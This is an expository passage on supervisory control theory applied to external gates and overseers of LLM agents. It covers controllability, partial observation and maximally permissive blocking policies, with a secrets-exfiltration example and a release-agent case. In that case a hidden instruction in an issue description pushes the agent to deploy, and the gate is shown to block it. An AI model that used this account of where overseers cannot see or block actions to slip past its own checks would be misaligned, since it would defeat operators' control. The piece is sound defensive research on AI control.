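# How permissive an external overseer of an AI agent can be while still guaranteeing safety

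## What makes an overseer safe, and what makes it permissive?

An external overseer of an AI agent is a component outside the agent that watches the agent's actions and can block some of them. These agents are AI systems, mostly built on large language models, that call tools to run code, read files, send messages or deploy software. The overseer may be a permission check in front of those tools, a firewall around the machine, or a program that tracks how many approvals a human has given and how many the agent has used. Each of these restricts the agent, which may then get less work done. The question is therefore how permissive an overseer can be while still guaranteeing that no forbidden sequence of events happens.

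Control engineers have studied this question since the early 1980s in a field called supervisory control theory. The theory covers systems that move in discrete steps, such as a production line or a communication protocol, and an external supervisor that can prevent some of those steps. The central problem is whether a single blocking policy can rule out all harm while allowing everything that any other safe policy allows. If the supervisor sees every step, such a policy exists whenever any safe policy does, but there is often no such policy if the supervisor sees only some steps.

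*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents. Its main example is a release agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and deploys. An attacker might hide a line in the issue description that tells the agent to deploy immediately. If the model were the only safeguard and it was fooled, the agent would deploy the release, which can't be undone. Gu and Zhu therefore place a gate between the model and its tools, which admits or refuses each proposed call. The gate's net and supervisor check whether the tests have run and whether there is an approval the agent hasn't yet used, rather than whether any text looks malicious.

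The overseer described here exercises what Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call "control", meaning measures that prevent failures before or during operation. They use "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact, where the aim is often to detect and repair failures. A monitor that raises an alarm only after secrets have leaked is therefore not an overseer in the sense used here.

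### Where the framework comes from

By 1980 control theory had settled concepts for systems governed by differential equations. These concepts did not fit factories, traffic or databases, and analysts of those systems relied heavily on simulation. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts that there was hardly any method for deriving a controller from a specification, and often no clear distinction between the controller and the system it controlled. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed a framework that separated the two. Computer scientists thought the proposal trivial, and control theorists thought it irrelevant. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", but the third journal Ramadge and Wonham tried accepted the paper.

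*Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) describes a system by the sequences of events it can generate, and reduces finding a supervisor to finding the largest enforceable part of a given set of legal sequences. In 1988, two papers extended this framework to supervisors that do not see every event: *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham) and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues).

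The founders chose the name "supervisor" because engineers ordinarily use "controller" for something that forces things to happen, and theirs only prevents them. Similarly, an agent's overseer can refuse a deployment but cannot make the agent run the tests.

### Events: which can the overseer block, and which can it see?

An event is one step of the agent or of its environment. The basic model records the order of events but not when they happen. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) justifies this for properties that do not depend on timing. A rule such as "no more than one payment per hour" would need a model that includes time.

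Whoever models the system decides what counts as an event. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) lists tool calls, model outputs, tool returns and model inputs as events at the agent's interface. Only tool calls take up a position in the trace it supervises, on the grounds that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it issues. Gu and Zhu give tool results their own steps, because a bad result can put the system in a dangerous state even if the agent makes no further call.

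Events are either controllable, meaning the overseer can block them, or uncontrollable. In the older literature, the typical uncontrollable events are machine breakdowns and lost packets. For a language-model agent, Gu and Zhu count the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool outcomes, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. Human approval is uncontrollable because the overseer has no say in whether the human approves. It can only block what the agent tries to do afterwards.

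Events are also either observable, meaning that the overseer sees them happen, or unobservable, and this division is independent of the first. Ramadge and Wonham's survey gives the example of two vehicles sharing a one-way track with stoplights and detectors at various junctions. The overseer can use a light to hold a vehicle back and learns from a detector that a vehicle has passed, but the theory doesn't require the light and the detector to be at the same spot. In the worked example in Yin and Lafortune's *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* (2016), the overseer sees two events and can block two others.

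An overseer can block something it cannot see by setting permissions in advance. For example, an administrator can open or close a network port without keeping a log of the connections that pass through it.

| | The overseer sees it | The overseer does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **It can block it** | a tool call that passes through a gate | a connection through a port that it can close but does not log |
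| **It cannot block it** | the result of that call; a human approval given through the gate | an incident in production that nobody reports |

### Behaviours and policies

Σ is the finite set of events, and ε is the empty sequence. The behaviour L of a system is the set of all event sequences it can produce when nobody interferes. Control theory calls such a set a language. L is prefix-closed, meaning that if a sequence can occur, so can every initial part of it, because the system must produce that part first. L can be infinite. One of Ramadge and Wonham's examples is the set of all sequences in which, at every point, a worker has taken no more parts from a buffer than a machine has put in.

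The allowed behaviour K is the part of L that contains no harm. Gu and Zhu's rule for the release agent is that deployments may never outnumber approvals, which has the same form as the buffer rule, with approvals in place of parts. K is also prefix-closed, at least when safety is the only requirement, because no continuation can make a forbidden sequence allowed.

A very small example is enough to show most of what follows. A coding agent may read a file of secrets (event r) and open a network connection (event n). It can do each at most once, in either order, so

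L = {ε, r, n, rn, nr}.

The danger is that it reads the secrets and then sends them out. Only "read, then connect" is forbidden, which leaves

K = {ε, r, n, nr}.

The example assumes that the connection is a single exchange that ends before the next event, so the sequence nr is harmless. Both events are controllable. The overseer will log both, one, or neither, depending on the case.

The rule is an old one in computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), illustrates run-time enforcement with a two-state automaton for "no Send after FileRead", which starts in a state that allows sending and moves at the first file read to one that doesn't. Schneider also proves that a monitor that only watches the steps of a run can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged on its own and every violation occurs at a definite step. "No information flows from the secrets file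 to the outside" doesn't qualify, because whether information flows in one run depends on what would have happened in others. K is therefore a stand-in for what the owner of the secrets wants. It forbids harmless connections made after a read, and a badly drawn K also misses leaks. Gu and Zhu, for example, exclude from their guarantee the case in which a permitted call carries the secret in its arguments.

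A policy specifies which events the overseer enables next after each history it might have seen. The exact definition uses the projection P, which erases the unobservable events from a sequence. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) gives the standard recursive definition of P. If the overseer of the coding agent does not log reads, then P(rn) = n and P(r) = ε. A policy S is a function that assigns to each observed history in P(L) a set of enabled events, which must include every uncontrollable event. This requirement has not changed since the 1980s, and *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) still uses it.

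Let L(S/G) be the behaviour of the system G under policy S. It contains ε, and it contains a longer sequence sσ (the sequence s followed by the event σ) exactly when

- s is already in L(S/G),
- sσ is in L, so the system is able to produce σ at this point, and
- σ is in S(P(s)), so the policy enables σ after what the overseer has seen.

An enabled event may never occur, because the agent might not attempt it. Since S depends only on P(s), the overseer cannot react to unobservable events, so the set of enabled events stays the same while they occur.

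### Safe, maximal, most permissive

A policy S is safe if L(S/G) ⊆ K, meaning that no forbidden sequence can occur under it. This is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. It holds whether the agent is well-meaning, confused or controlled by an attacker, because L already contains everything the agent could do. However, it covers only behavior included in the model.

An overseer can't prevent a harm by refusing the last step before it if that step is uncontrollable, meaning the overseer cannot refuse it. Gu and Zhu found this problem with the release agent. After a rollout starts, an incident may freeze all releases, and the rollout may still go live. They found that safe deployment needs another step after the start that the overseer can still refuse, which a two-phase rollout provides. Without that step, a safe overseer would have to stop rollouts from starting, including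 the many that would have gone well.

Policy A is more permissive than policy B if every sequence possible under B is also possible under A, and at least one other sequence is possible only under A. This is written L(B/G) ⊊ L(A/G). The definition does not depend on how often the overseer blocks an action in practice. It also leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because each policy may allow a sequence that the other prevents.

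"The best safe policy" can mean two things. A safe policy is *maximal* if no other safe policy allows everything it allows and more. It is *most permissive* if it allows everything that any safe policy allows. Every most permissive policy is maximal, but a maximal policy need not be most permissive. If two maximal policies allow different behaviours, neither allows everything the other does, and no safe policy allows everything that both allow. If a most permissive policy exists, the behaviour it allows is unique, because two such behaviours would have to contain each other. Control theorists call this behaviour the supremal solution. The policy itself need not be unique, because two policies can allow the same sequences while differing on histories that never arise or on events that the system could not produce.

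The literature uses "maximally permissive" both for the most permissive policy and for one that is only maximal. Gu and Zhu mean the most permissive policy, one that admits whatever any other safe and nonblocking policy admits at every point that other policy reaches. Goorden and Reniers, in *Supervisor synthesis under partial observation of uncontrollable events using full observation synthesis* (2024), define the phrase as "not strictly exceeded", which is maximality. Yin and Lafortune use it in the title of *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, and say in the abstract that several incomparable solutions may exist. Confusing the two notions is harmless under full observation, where they describe the same behaviour, but under partial observation it hides the main difficulty, which is that there may be several maximal policies and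 no most permissive one.

### Why is it not enough to be safe?

The simplest policy blocks every controllable event. Schneider observes that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety rule, even if no runs remain. Wonham and colleagues explain that the theory asks for permissiveness because disabling everything would often solve the problem if safety were the only requirement.

Blocking everything is often safe, but not always, because uncontrollable events can still occur and may do harm on their own. In that case no policy is safe, since every policy has to enable the uncontrollable events and so allows at least what the block-everything policy allows. A safe policy therefore exists exactly when blocking everything is safe. The coding agent has no uncontrollable events, so blocking everything leaves the behaviour {ε}, meaning the agent does nothing and the secrets stay where they are.

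Control theorists exclude some useless policies with a second requirement. They mark certain sequences as finished tasks. A policy is nonblocking if every sequence that can occur under it can still be extended to a finished one under the same policy. A policy that blocks everything usually fails this test. A spending limit also fails if it lets the agent start a job and run out of budget halfway.

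Ramadge and Wonham's survey illustrates safety, permissiveness and nonblocking with a maze of five rooms. A cat starts in room 2 and a mouse in room 4. Each animal has its own one-way or two-way doors, and the overseer can shut every door but one. The overseer must never let the animals be in the same room, must ensure that both can always get back to where they started, and should otherwise give them as much freedom as possible. The resulting policy needs only two internal states. At the start, either animal may leave its room. If the cat leaves first, the overseer shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the overseer keeps the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

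Nonblocking requires only that the agent *can* finish, so the agent may still run forever without finishing. The strength of the requirement also depends on which endings count. Gu and Zhu accept a completed task, but also a run in which the agent stops without acting or hands the task to a human. The last two are sensible endings for an agent in trouble. But if the handover is always available, an overseer that refuses every other call is safe and nonblocking, yet useless. Requiring the overseer to be permissive as well rules this out.

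Much of the work on partial observation leaves nonblocking aside. Yin and Lafortune's paper on maximal permissiveness does so, as does *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies* (Ben Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1996), which treats every state of the system as an acceptable place to stop. In the secrets file example, the coding agent may likewise end its run after any sequence in K, so the only remaining question is how much of K a safe overseer can allow.

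## Is there a single best blocking policy when the overseer sees everything?

If the overseer sees every event, a most permissive policy exists whenever any safe policy exists. In the secrets example, an overseer that blocks only the connection after a read allows exactly the sequences in K = {ε, r, n, nr}, so the agent can still carry out every harmless sequence.

Uncontrollable events make the problem harder. Suppose a background service opens the connection at an unpredictable moment and the overseer cannot stop it. The overseer can no longer produce K, because the connection may follow any read. It has to block the read until the connection has happened, which leaves {ε, n, nr}. The sequence r is harmless in itself and is excluded only because n may follow it.

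### Which behaviours can an overseer produce?

Let M be a nonempty, prefix-closed part of L. M is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. That is, for every sequence s in M and every uncontrollable event u, if su is in L, then su is in M. In the example with the background service, K is not controllable, because r is in K and the uncontrollable event n can follow it, but rn is not in K.

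Ramadge and Wonham state that the controllable behaviours are exactly the ones an overseer can produce. If M is the behaviour under some policy, that policy must enable every uncontrollable event u after each history s in M, so su belongs to M whenever the system can produce it, and M is controllable. Conversely, if M is controllable, an overseer can use a policy that enables, after each history s in M, all uncontrollable events and every event σ with sσ in M. The uncontrollable events cannot lead out of M, so by induction on sequence length the system produces exactly M. This construction relies on full observation because it chooses the enabled events separately for each s.

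### Why safe policies combine

The union M of any collection of controllable, prefix-closed parts of K is also a controllable, prefix-closed part of K. To see that M is controllable, let s be a sequence in M and u an uncontrollable event that can follow it. Some member of the collection contains s. That member is controllable, so it also contains su, and so does M.

The union of all the controllable, prefix-closed parts of K is itself such a part, and it contains all the others. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage of K, written K↑. The behaviour under any safe policy is a controllable part of K, so it lies inside K↑. If K↑ is empty, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, some policy produces K↑, and that policy is the most permissive safe one.

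The union can also be understood as a combination of policies. In the original secrets example, where both events are controllable, policy A allows a read and never a connection. Policy B allows a connection first and a read afterwards. Neither is more permissive than the other. An overseer can combine them by enabling, after each history, every event enabled by at least one policy that allows that history. At the start it enables both events. If a read happens first, it follows A from then on, because B doesn't allow a read first. If a connection happens first, it follows B. The result is K. The overseer can do this only because it knows which of the two events has happened.

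The argument still holds if the agent must always be able to finish. Each sequence in the union is allowed by some nonblocking policy, and that policy already allows a way to finish from there.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether any safe overseer would let an agent complete a given list of workflows. Ramadge and Wonham show that it is enough to compute K↑ and check whether it contains them. If a workflow is missing, no safe policy will allow it, and the operator has to change the system or the rule.

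Not every requirement lets policies be combined in this way. Suppose an agent may reread its files as often as it likes but must eventually hand in its work. If the agent keeps acting, a policy that allows ten rereadings meets the requirement, and so does one that allows a thousand. A policy that allowed whatever any such policy allows would put no limit on rereading, so the agent might never hand anything in. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020), in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, explain this distinction using games between the overseer and the system. A most permissive solution exists if the overseer only has to keep it possible for the system to finish. One may not exist in standard Büchi games, where a player must bring about some goal again and again whatever the opponent does.

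Ramadge and Wonham add that there may also be no best solution when the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. Giving the overseer more powers causes less trouble, since *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the union argument to supervisors that can force some events as well as block others.

### Computing the policy

K↑ may contain infinitely many sequences, so nobody can find it by listing controllable behaviours and merging them. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterise it as the largest fixed point of an operator on behaviours. They start from K and apply the operator repeatedly. This reaches K↑ in finitely many steps if finite automata describe both the system and the rule.

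In practice the algorithm works on states. A state records whatever matters for the future, such as "tests passed, one unused approval, releases not frozen". Starting from a finite map of all reachable states and the events between them, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until there are no more.
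3. Delete every state from which the agent can no longer reach an accepted ending through the states that remain.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm must return to step 2 because an uncontrollable event may lead from a state that survived the first round to one that step 3 has just removed. In a worked example by Schmuck and colleagues, the algorithm deletes even an accepted ending, because the process may continue from there, through an uncontrollable event, into a part of the map with no accepted ending.

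If the initial state survives, the overseer's policy in each surviving state is to enable all the uncontrollable events and the controllable events that lead to surviving states. If the initial state does not survive, no safe and nonblocking policy exists.

The algorithm never deletes a state that the system could reach under any other safe and nonblocking policy. None of the states reachable under such a policy is forbidden, no uncontrollable event leads out of the set they form, and each has a path to an accepted ending inside that set. So no step of the algorithm can be the first to delete one of them. Gu and Zhu use this argument to prove that their gate is the most permissive. The gate needs no memory beyond the current state, so at run time it only looks up the proposed call in a table.

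Each round of deletions removes at least one state or ends the computation, as *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) notes for the standard version. With n states and e events, there are therefore at most n rounds. Each round takes time proportional to ne, so the whole computation takes O(n²e). *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* lowers this bound to O(max(n², ne)) by translating the problem into a Büchi game with two positions for each state. Such games generally lack a most permissive strategy, but the translation still works because the game is used only to find out which states can survive.

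The computation required is polynomial in the number of states, which is often enormous. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, states. The states of agents that share tools multiply in the same way. Gu and Zhu's model grows further when approvals carry data, such as the hash of a file a human has approved, because it then needs separate places for each possible value.

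Some problems have enough structure that they can be solved without building the full map. Ramadge and Wonham consider p independent processes, of which at most k may be in a critical section at once. They report a method for computing the least restrictive solution in time polynomial in p and in the size of each process. But if the processes share even one event, no polynomial-time method solves the problem in general.

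Splitting the rule can also help. Suppose that one gate enforces an approval rule, another enforces a spending limit, and a call goes through only if both admit it. For pure safety rules, Ramadge and Wonham show that

(K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ = K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑,

so an engineer can compute the two policies separately and lose no permissiveness by running them side by side. This can fail once the agent also has to be able to finish. A gate that insists on the security scan before the tests leaves the agent a way to finish, and so does one that insists on the tests before the scan. Together they stop it from doing either.

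### Agents with infinitely many states

The union argument doesn't need the finite map that the deletion algorithm requires. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) applies the argument to supervising agent programs that may have infinitely many states. ConGolog is a logic-based language for agent programs that leave some choices open. In the restricted version used in the paper, the actions taken so far determine what remains of the program, so a program corresponds to a set of action sequences. Whether the supervisor can block an action may depend on the situation.

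De Giacomo and colleagues define the maximally permissive supervisor as the union of all controllable sets of complete runs that satisfy the specification. They prove that this supervisor always exists and is unique, though the union may be empty, in which case the supervisor permits no runs.

In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, an agent repeatedly picks up an object, uses it any number of times and then discards it. The object may break during use, in which case the agent repairs it. The specification says that no object may break more than once. Breaking is uncontrollable, so the best the supervisor can do is make the agent discard an object after its first repair without using it again. If the supervisor could block breakages, it would let the agent keep using the repaired object and prevent the second breakage. De Giacomo and colleagues compare this with relaxing the specification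 until it no longer restricts uncontrollable actions. The relaxed specification is easy to enforce, but in this example the agent behaves exactly as it would without a supervisor.

The supervisor can also apply the most permissive policy without computing it in advance. Before admitting a controllable action, it checks every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could directly follow, and refuses the action if any of them would violate the specification. With this check alone, the agent may get stuck halfway if it takes a harmless action and the next one is too dangerous to allow. The supervisor therefore also has to search ahead for a complete run, which moves some of the planning to run time.

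### The release agent

Gu and Zhu model their release agent as a Petri net. Such a net has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which take marks from some places and put marks in others. The state of the system is how many marks each place holds. An approval is a mark that a rollout uses up.

The designer can enforce the rule that deployments may never outnumber approvals without the deletion algorithm, by adding one place that counts unspent approvals. This works for any number of approvals. If the overseer can block deployments, it is also the most permissive way to enforce that rule alone. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish. It also isn't enough to enforce a condition that an uncontrollable event can undo, such as "releases are not frozen", for which Gu and Zhu need the full computation.

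Their net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, and the results must pass a judgement before the agent can ask for human review. It can start a rollout if it has an approval and a free slot in the release schedule and no freeze is in effect. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and a thaw ends the freeze. The forbidden states are those in which a release went live during a freeze. A run ends when the release is live, when the patch fails the judgement or the review, or when a freeze begins during a rollout and the agent aborts the rollout.

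Gu and Zhu ran the synthesis on five versions of this workflow. In the one-phase versions, a rollout goes live as soon as it completes. In the two-phase version, completing the rollout only stages the release, and a separate call publishes it.

| Version of the workflow | All states | Left after deletions for safety | Left after all deletions | Reached under the resulting policy | Can it deploy? |
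|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, completion can be blocked, no abort and no thaw | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort and thaw | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but completion cannot be blocked | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Two phases, completion cannot be blocked | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first two versions, the requirement that the agent can finish prevents deployment. An incident may occur just after the human approves the release, and because the freeze never ends, the agent can then never use the approval. Being able to abort a rollout doesn't help, because the agent hasn't started one. In the third version, the freeze can end, so the agent can wait and then deploy.

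However, in the third version the gate can hold back a rollout that is already under way. The deployment infrastructure actually completes the rollout without any further call from the agent, so the gate has nothing to refuse. The fourth version corrects this. Step 1 of the algorithm then deletes the two states in which a release went live during a freeze, one with the freeze still on and one after the thaw. Step 2 deletes the state with a rollout under way during a freeze, because the rollout may complete. It then deletes the state with a rollout under way and no freeze, because an incident may come before completion. This leaves 26 states, none with a rollout under way, so the gate must refuse every request to start one. Approvals are now useless, and step 3 deletes the two states in which the agent holds one.

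The resulting policy never allows a deployment. Because it is the most permissive safe and nonblocking policy, no other such policy allows one either. Gu and Zhu's result also rules out deployment under safe policies that let the agent get stuck, because step 2 alone removes every state with a rollout under way.

Oddly, the policy for the fourth version also blocks the human from approving, so that the agent never holds a useless approval. The table allows this because it counts the judgement and the review as controllable, although a real gate cannot control a reviewer. When Gu and Zhu make both uncontrollable, the deletions spread backwards. A patch under review is already in a state that must be deleted, because the reviewer might approve it, and so is a patch that might pass the judgement. Only six states remain, all of them endings. Since the initial state is deleted, no safe overseer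 can guarantee that the agent is always able to finish. A gate could still be safe by letting the agent work until it has an approval and then refusing the rollout.

The two-phase version solves the problem. If an incident happens during the rollout, the release waits in staging until the thaw, or the agent aborts it. The algorithm deletes only the two forbidden states, even when the judgement and the review are uncontrollable. The policy blocks only one event that the net would otherwise allow, which is publishing a staged release during a freeze. If the agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction to "publish now" during a freeze, the gate blocks the call, but it allows the same call after the thaw.

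The last two versions have the same agent and safety rule, and the overseer sees the same things in both. So how much a safe overseer can permit depends partly on where the workflow's designers put steps that the gate can refuse.

The comparison also shows that safety depends on classifying events correctly. If an engineer wrongly lists completion as blockable, the algorithm returns the policy for the third version. That policy is safe in the model, but it lets rollouts start on the assumption that the gate can block their completion later. In a real incident, the gate could not. The two-phase rollout has a similar requirement for its extra step, publishing. If publishing took several minutes, an incident could occur after the gate admitted the call but before the release went live, and the original problem would return. Gu and Zhu rule this out by assuming that an admitted action takes effect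 with no external event in between.

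## Why can several best policies exist when the overseer sees only part?

The most permissive policy under full observation relies on the overseer knowing exactly what has happened. Gu and Zhu's supervisor, for example, bases each decision on the complete state of the net. Many overseers know less. Suppose the coding agent's overseer logs network connections but not file reads. While the log is empty, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have read the secrets. A connection is harmless in the first case and a leak in the second. The overseer can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to allow the connection in both or block it in both.

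### What can an overseer enforce with an incomplete log?

Two histories s and t look alike to the overseer if P(s) = P(t), meaning that they leave the same log. Let M be a nonempty, prefix-closed part of L. M is *observable* if, for all s and t in M that look alike and for every event σ,

if sσ is in M and tσ is in L, then tσ is in M.

In other words, the overseer never has to enable σ after one history and block it after another that looks the same. The condition covers only histories in M, so the overseer can ignore any history that its own policy prevents. It also doesn't matter if σ is impossible after t, since enabling an impossible event does no harm.

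In Ramadge and Wonham's rough explanation, the condition requires the log to hold enough information to decide whether the next event would lead out of M. The overseer need not be able to work out what happened. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives an example in which the system begins with one of two unseen events, a or b. The rule allows c after a but not after b, so no overseer can enforce it exactly. The rule also forbids d after a, but the overseer can keep d disabled, since d can't follow b anyway.

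A policy that produces exactly M exists if and only if M is controllable and observable. Lin and Wonham, as well as Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues, published this central theorem in 1988.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose a policy S produces M, s and t in M look alike, and sσ is in M. Then S enables σ after the log P(s). The log after t is the same, so S also enables σ after t. If the system can produce σ after t, then tσ occurs under S and belongs to M. M is controllable for the same reason as under full observation.

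For the other direction, let the overseer enable, after each log w, all uncontrollable events and every event σ for which M contains some s with P(s) = w and also contains sσ. Every sequence in M can then occur. Nothing else can, because whenever a history t is in M and an enabled event σ can follow it, tσ is also in M. If σ is uncontrollable, this holds because M is controllable. Otherwise, the overseer enabled σ because M contains both s and sσ for some history s with the same log as t, so tσ is in M because M is observable.

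Neither condition implies the other. If the overseer logs everything but a background service opens the connection, K is observable but not controllable. If the overseer can block both events but logs only connections, K is controllable but not observable. For systems with marked finished tasks, Su adds a third condition that the target must include every finished task its own sequences pass through.

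### Four ways of logging the same agent

The coding agent's overseer can block both reads and connections, so every prefix-closed subset of K = {ε, r, n, nr} is controllable and we only need to check observability.

The overseer must tell apart only one pair of histories in K, ε and r, because a connection is allowed after ε and forbidden after r. For every other pair, any event that can follow both histories is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. A read is allowed after ε and after n, a second connection is impossible after n, and nothing can follow nr. K is therefore observable exactly when the overseer logs reads, since only then do ε and r leave different logs.

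Ramadge and Wonham point out that this kind of agreement between histories need not be transitive. Here the overseer could treat n like ε or like r, but it can't treat ε like r.

| The overseer logs | Histories in K that look alike | Is K observable? | Behaviour under maximal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads and connections | none | yes | {ε, r, n, nr} |
| only reads | ε and n; r and nr | yes | {ε, r, n, nr} |
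| only connections | ε and r; n and nr | no | {ε, r} or {ε, n, nr} |
| neither | all four | no | {ε, r} or {ε, n} |

**Both.** No two histories look alike, so the definition holds trivially. The overseer blocks the connection after a read.

If the overseer logs only reads, it allows both events until the first read and then closes the network. It never learns whether the agent has connected, so it also keeps the network closed after nr (a connection, then a read). This takes no options away from the agent, which has already used its one connection.

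When the overseer sees only connections, K and its subset {ε, r, n} both fail the test, because ε and r look alike but a connection may follow only ε. The other nonempty, prefix-closed subsets of K are {ε}, {ε, r}, {ε, n} and {ε, n, nr}, and all of them are observable. In {ε, r}, the histories ε and r look alike, but no connection may follow either. In {ε, n, nr}, no other history looks like ε, because r is missing. The histories n and nr do look alike, but only a read can follow n, and the agent can't read again after nr. The maximal behaviours are {ε, r} and {ε, n, nr}, since neither contains the other and both {ε} and {ε, n} lie inside {ε, n, nr}.

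If the overseer sees neither reads nor connections, its log is always empty, so it can only choose one fixed set of permissions. Allowing only reads gives {ε, r}, and allowing only connections gives {ε, n}. Allowing both gives all of L, including the leak. The behaviour {ε, n, nr} is no longer observable, because it contains a read after n but not after ε, and the overseer can't tell ε and n apart.

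An overseer that logs neither connections nor reads can permit the agent only one more sequence, nr, if it starts logging connections. If it logs reads instead, it can permit every safe sequence, so logging connections as well adds nothing.

### Why the union argument fails

When the overseer logs only connections, the maximal behaviours are {ε, r}, which comes from the earlier policy A, and {ε, n, nr}, which comes from policy B. Policy A never opens the network, and policy B keeps the file closed until the agent has connected. A fully informed overseer could combine them, but one that doesn't log reads can't. If it enables both events and the agent reads the secrets, the log stays empty, so the network stays open and the agent can send the secrets out.

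The behaviours {ε, r} and {ε, n, nr} are both observable, but their union, K, is not. Each passes the test because it lacks one of the sequences that would clash, n in the first case and r in the second. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* calls the definition of observability "myopic" because it compares look-alike histories only within a single behaviour and leaves out those that the other behaviour would add. Controllability does not have this weakness, because it concerns one history at a time.

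An overseer that forces events instead of blocking them has the same trouble. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, give an example in which the system first takes one of two branches, unseen by the supervisor. On the left branch, either e₁ or f may follow, and both are harmless. On the right branch, either e₂ or f may follow, and e₂ is forbidden. The supervisor can force the choice of branch, and it can force f. One maximal policy forces the left branch and then leaves the system alone. Another leaves the choice of branch open and then forces f, which rules out e₂ but also the harmless e₁. No safe policy allows everything that these two allow. (Tong and Cai's own second policy also forces the right branch. That is stricter than necessary, since the left branch is safe too.)

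### How many maximal policies can there be?

Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues note that there may be infinitely many best policies. A small change to the coding agent is enough to make this happen. Suppose the overseer logs neither reads nor connections, but sees every call to the language model and can't block those calls. The agent can call the model any number of times, and can still read once and connect once, at any time.

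The overseer can now time its decisions by counting model calls. For any number m, it can allow network connections until the m-th call, then block them and allow reads of the secrets file. This is safe because no connection can follow a read. It also lets the agent make a connection and later read the file, which the overseer couldn't safely allow without counting calls.

Each of these policies is maximal. If the overseer opened the file any earlier, the agent could read it while the network was still open. If the overseer reopened the network later, the agent might already have read the secrets. A larger m gives the agent more time to connect but makes it wait longer to read, so no two policies are comparable. There is one maximal policy for every m, even though the system has only five states.

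### Allowing more now can mean blocking more later

An overseer that sees everything loses nothing by enabling an event that the most permissive policy allows, because it sees whether the event happens and can respond. Yin and Lafortune explain that under partial observation, enabling more events may make the overseer more uncertain, so it has to be more cautious afterwards.

An example in Yin and Lafortune's paper on range control has one visible event, o, and two invisible events that the overseer can block, c₁ and c₂. At the start, the system can produce c₁ or o. After o, c₂ is harmless if c₁ has not occurred, but leads to a forbidden state if c₁ came before o. If the overseer enables c₁ at the start, it must block c₂ after o. If it blocks c₁ at the start, it can enable c₂ after o, because c₁ cannot have occurred.

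Once the overseer enables c₁, it must block c₂, even in runs where c₁ never happens. If it blocks c₁ instead, it knows that c₁ hasn't happened, which it couldn't learn from its log. Similarly, policy B can safely open the network to the coding agent at the start because the file is closed, so the agent can't have read the secrets.

To keep a later event available, a maximal policy may therefore block an event that would be safe at that moment. Yin and Lafortune call a policy "greedy" if it enables as much as it safely can at every decision. They show that a greedy policy is maximal but may give up later behaviour that the agent needs more.

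### Who decides what the agent gives up?

Under full observation, the model and the safety rule together determine what a most permissive overseer blocks. When only connections are logged, A and B are both safe, and neither can be relaxed without allowing the leak. The better choice depends on the agent's job. A suits an agent that needs a password from the secrets file to repair a local database, while B suits one that downloads packages and then reads its credentials to configure them. B allows three sequences and A only two, but that doesn't make B better for every job, because B is useless when the agent has to read the secrets without ever going online.

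For pure safety rules, an algorithm published by Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues finds a maximal policy. Wonham and colleagues later doubted that asking for a maximal policy helps a designer much, since the designer would generally have no idea where to find one among all the possible policies, but this is too pessimistic for pure safety rules. The algorithm does require someone to rank the controllable events first, and different rankings may lead to different maximal policies.

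Yin and Lafortune ask the designer to specify a required behaviour R as well as the allowed behaviour K. They show why R is needed with an example of two behaviours, one containing every sequence in R and the other containing none. Both are safe and maximal, so those criteria alone give no reason to prefer the one that contains R.

Having several best policies to choose from also means that approving workflows one at a time, which works under full observation, can fail. When only connections are logged, one safe policy lets the agent start with a read and another lets it start with a connection, but no safe policy allows both. An operator who checked each workflow separately would therefore approve a combination that no safe overseer can allow.

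The operator can test the whole list R at once. After each log, any policy that allows R must enable every event that some workflow in R needs next, along with all uncontrollable events. A policy that enables only these events produces the smallest enforceable behaviour containing R. As Yin and Lafortune note, a safe policy that allows R exists exactly when this behaviour lies inside K. For R = {ε, r, n}, the agent needs both permissions while the log is empty, so the smallest enforceable behaviour is {ε, r, n, rn}. This includes the leak, rn, so the operator has to drop a workflow or start logging reads.

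### Intersections behave better than unions

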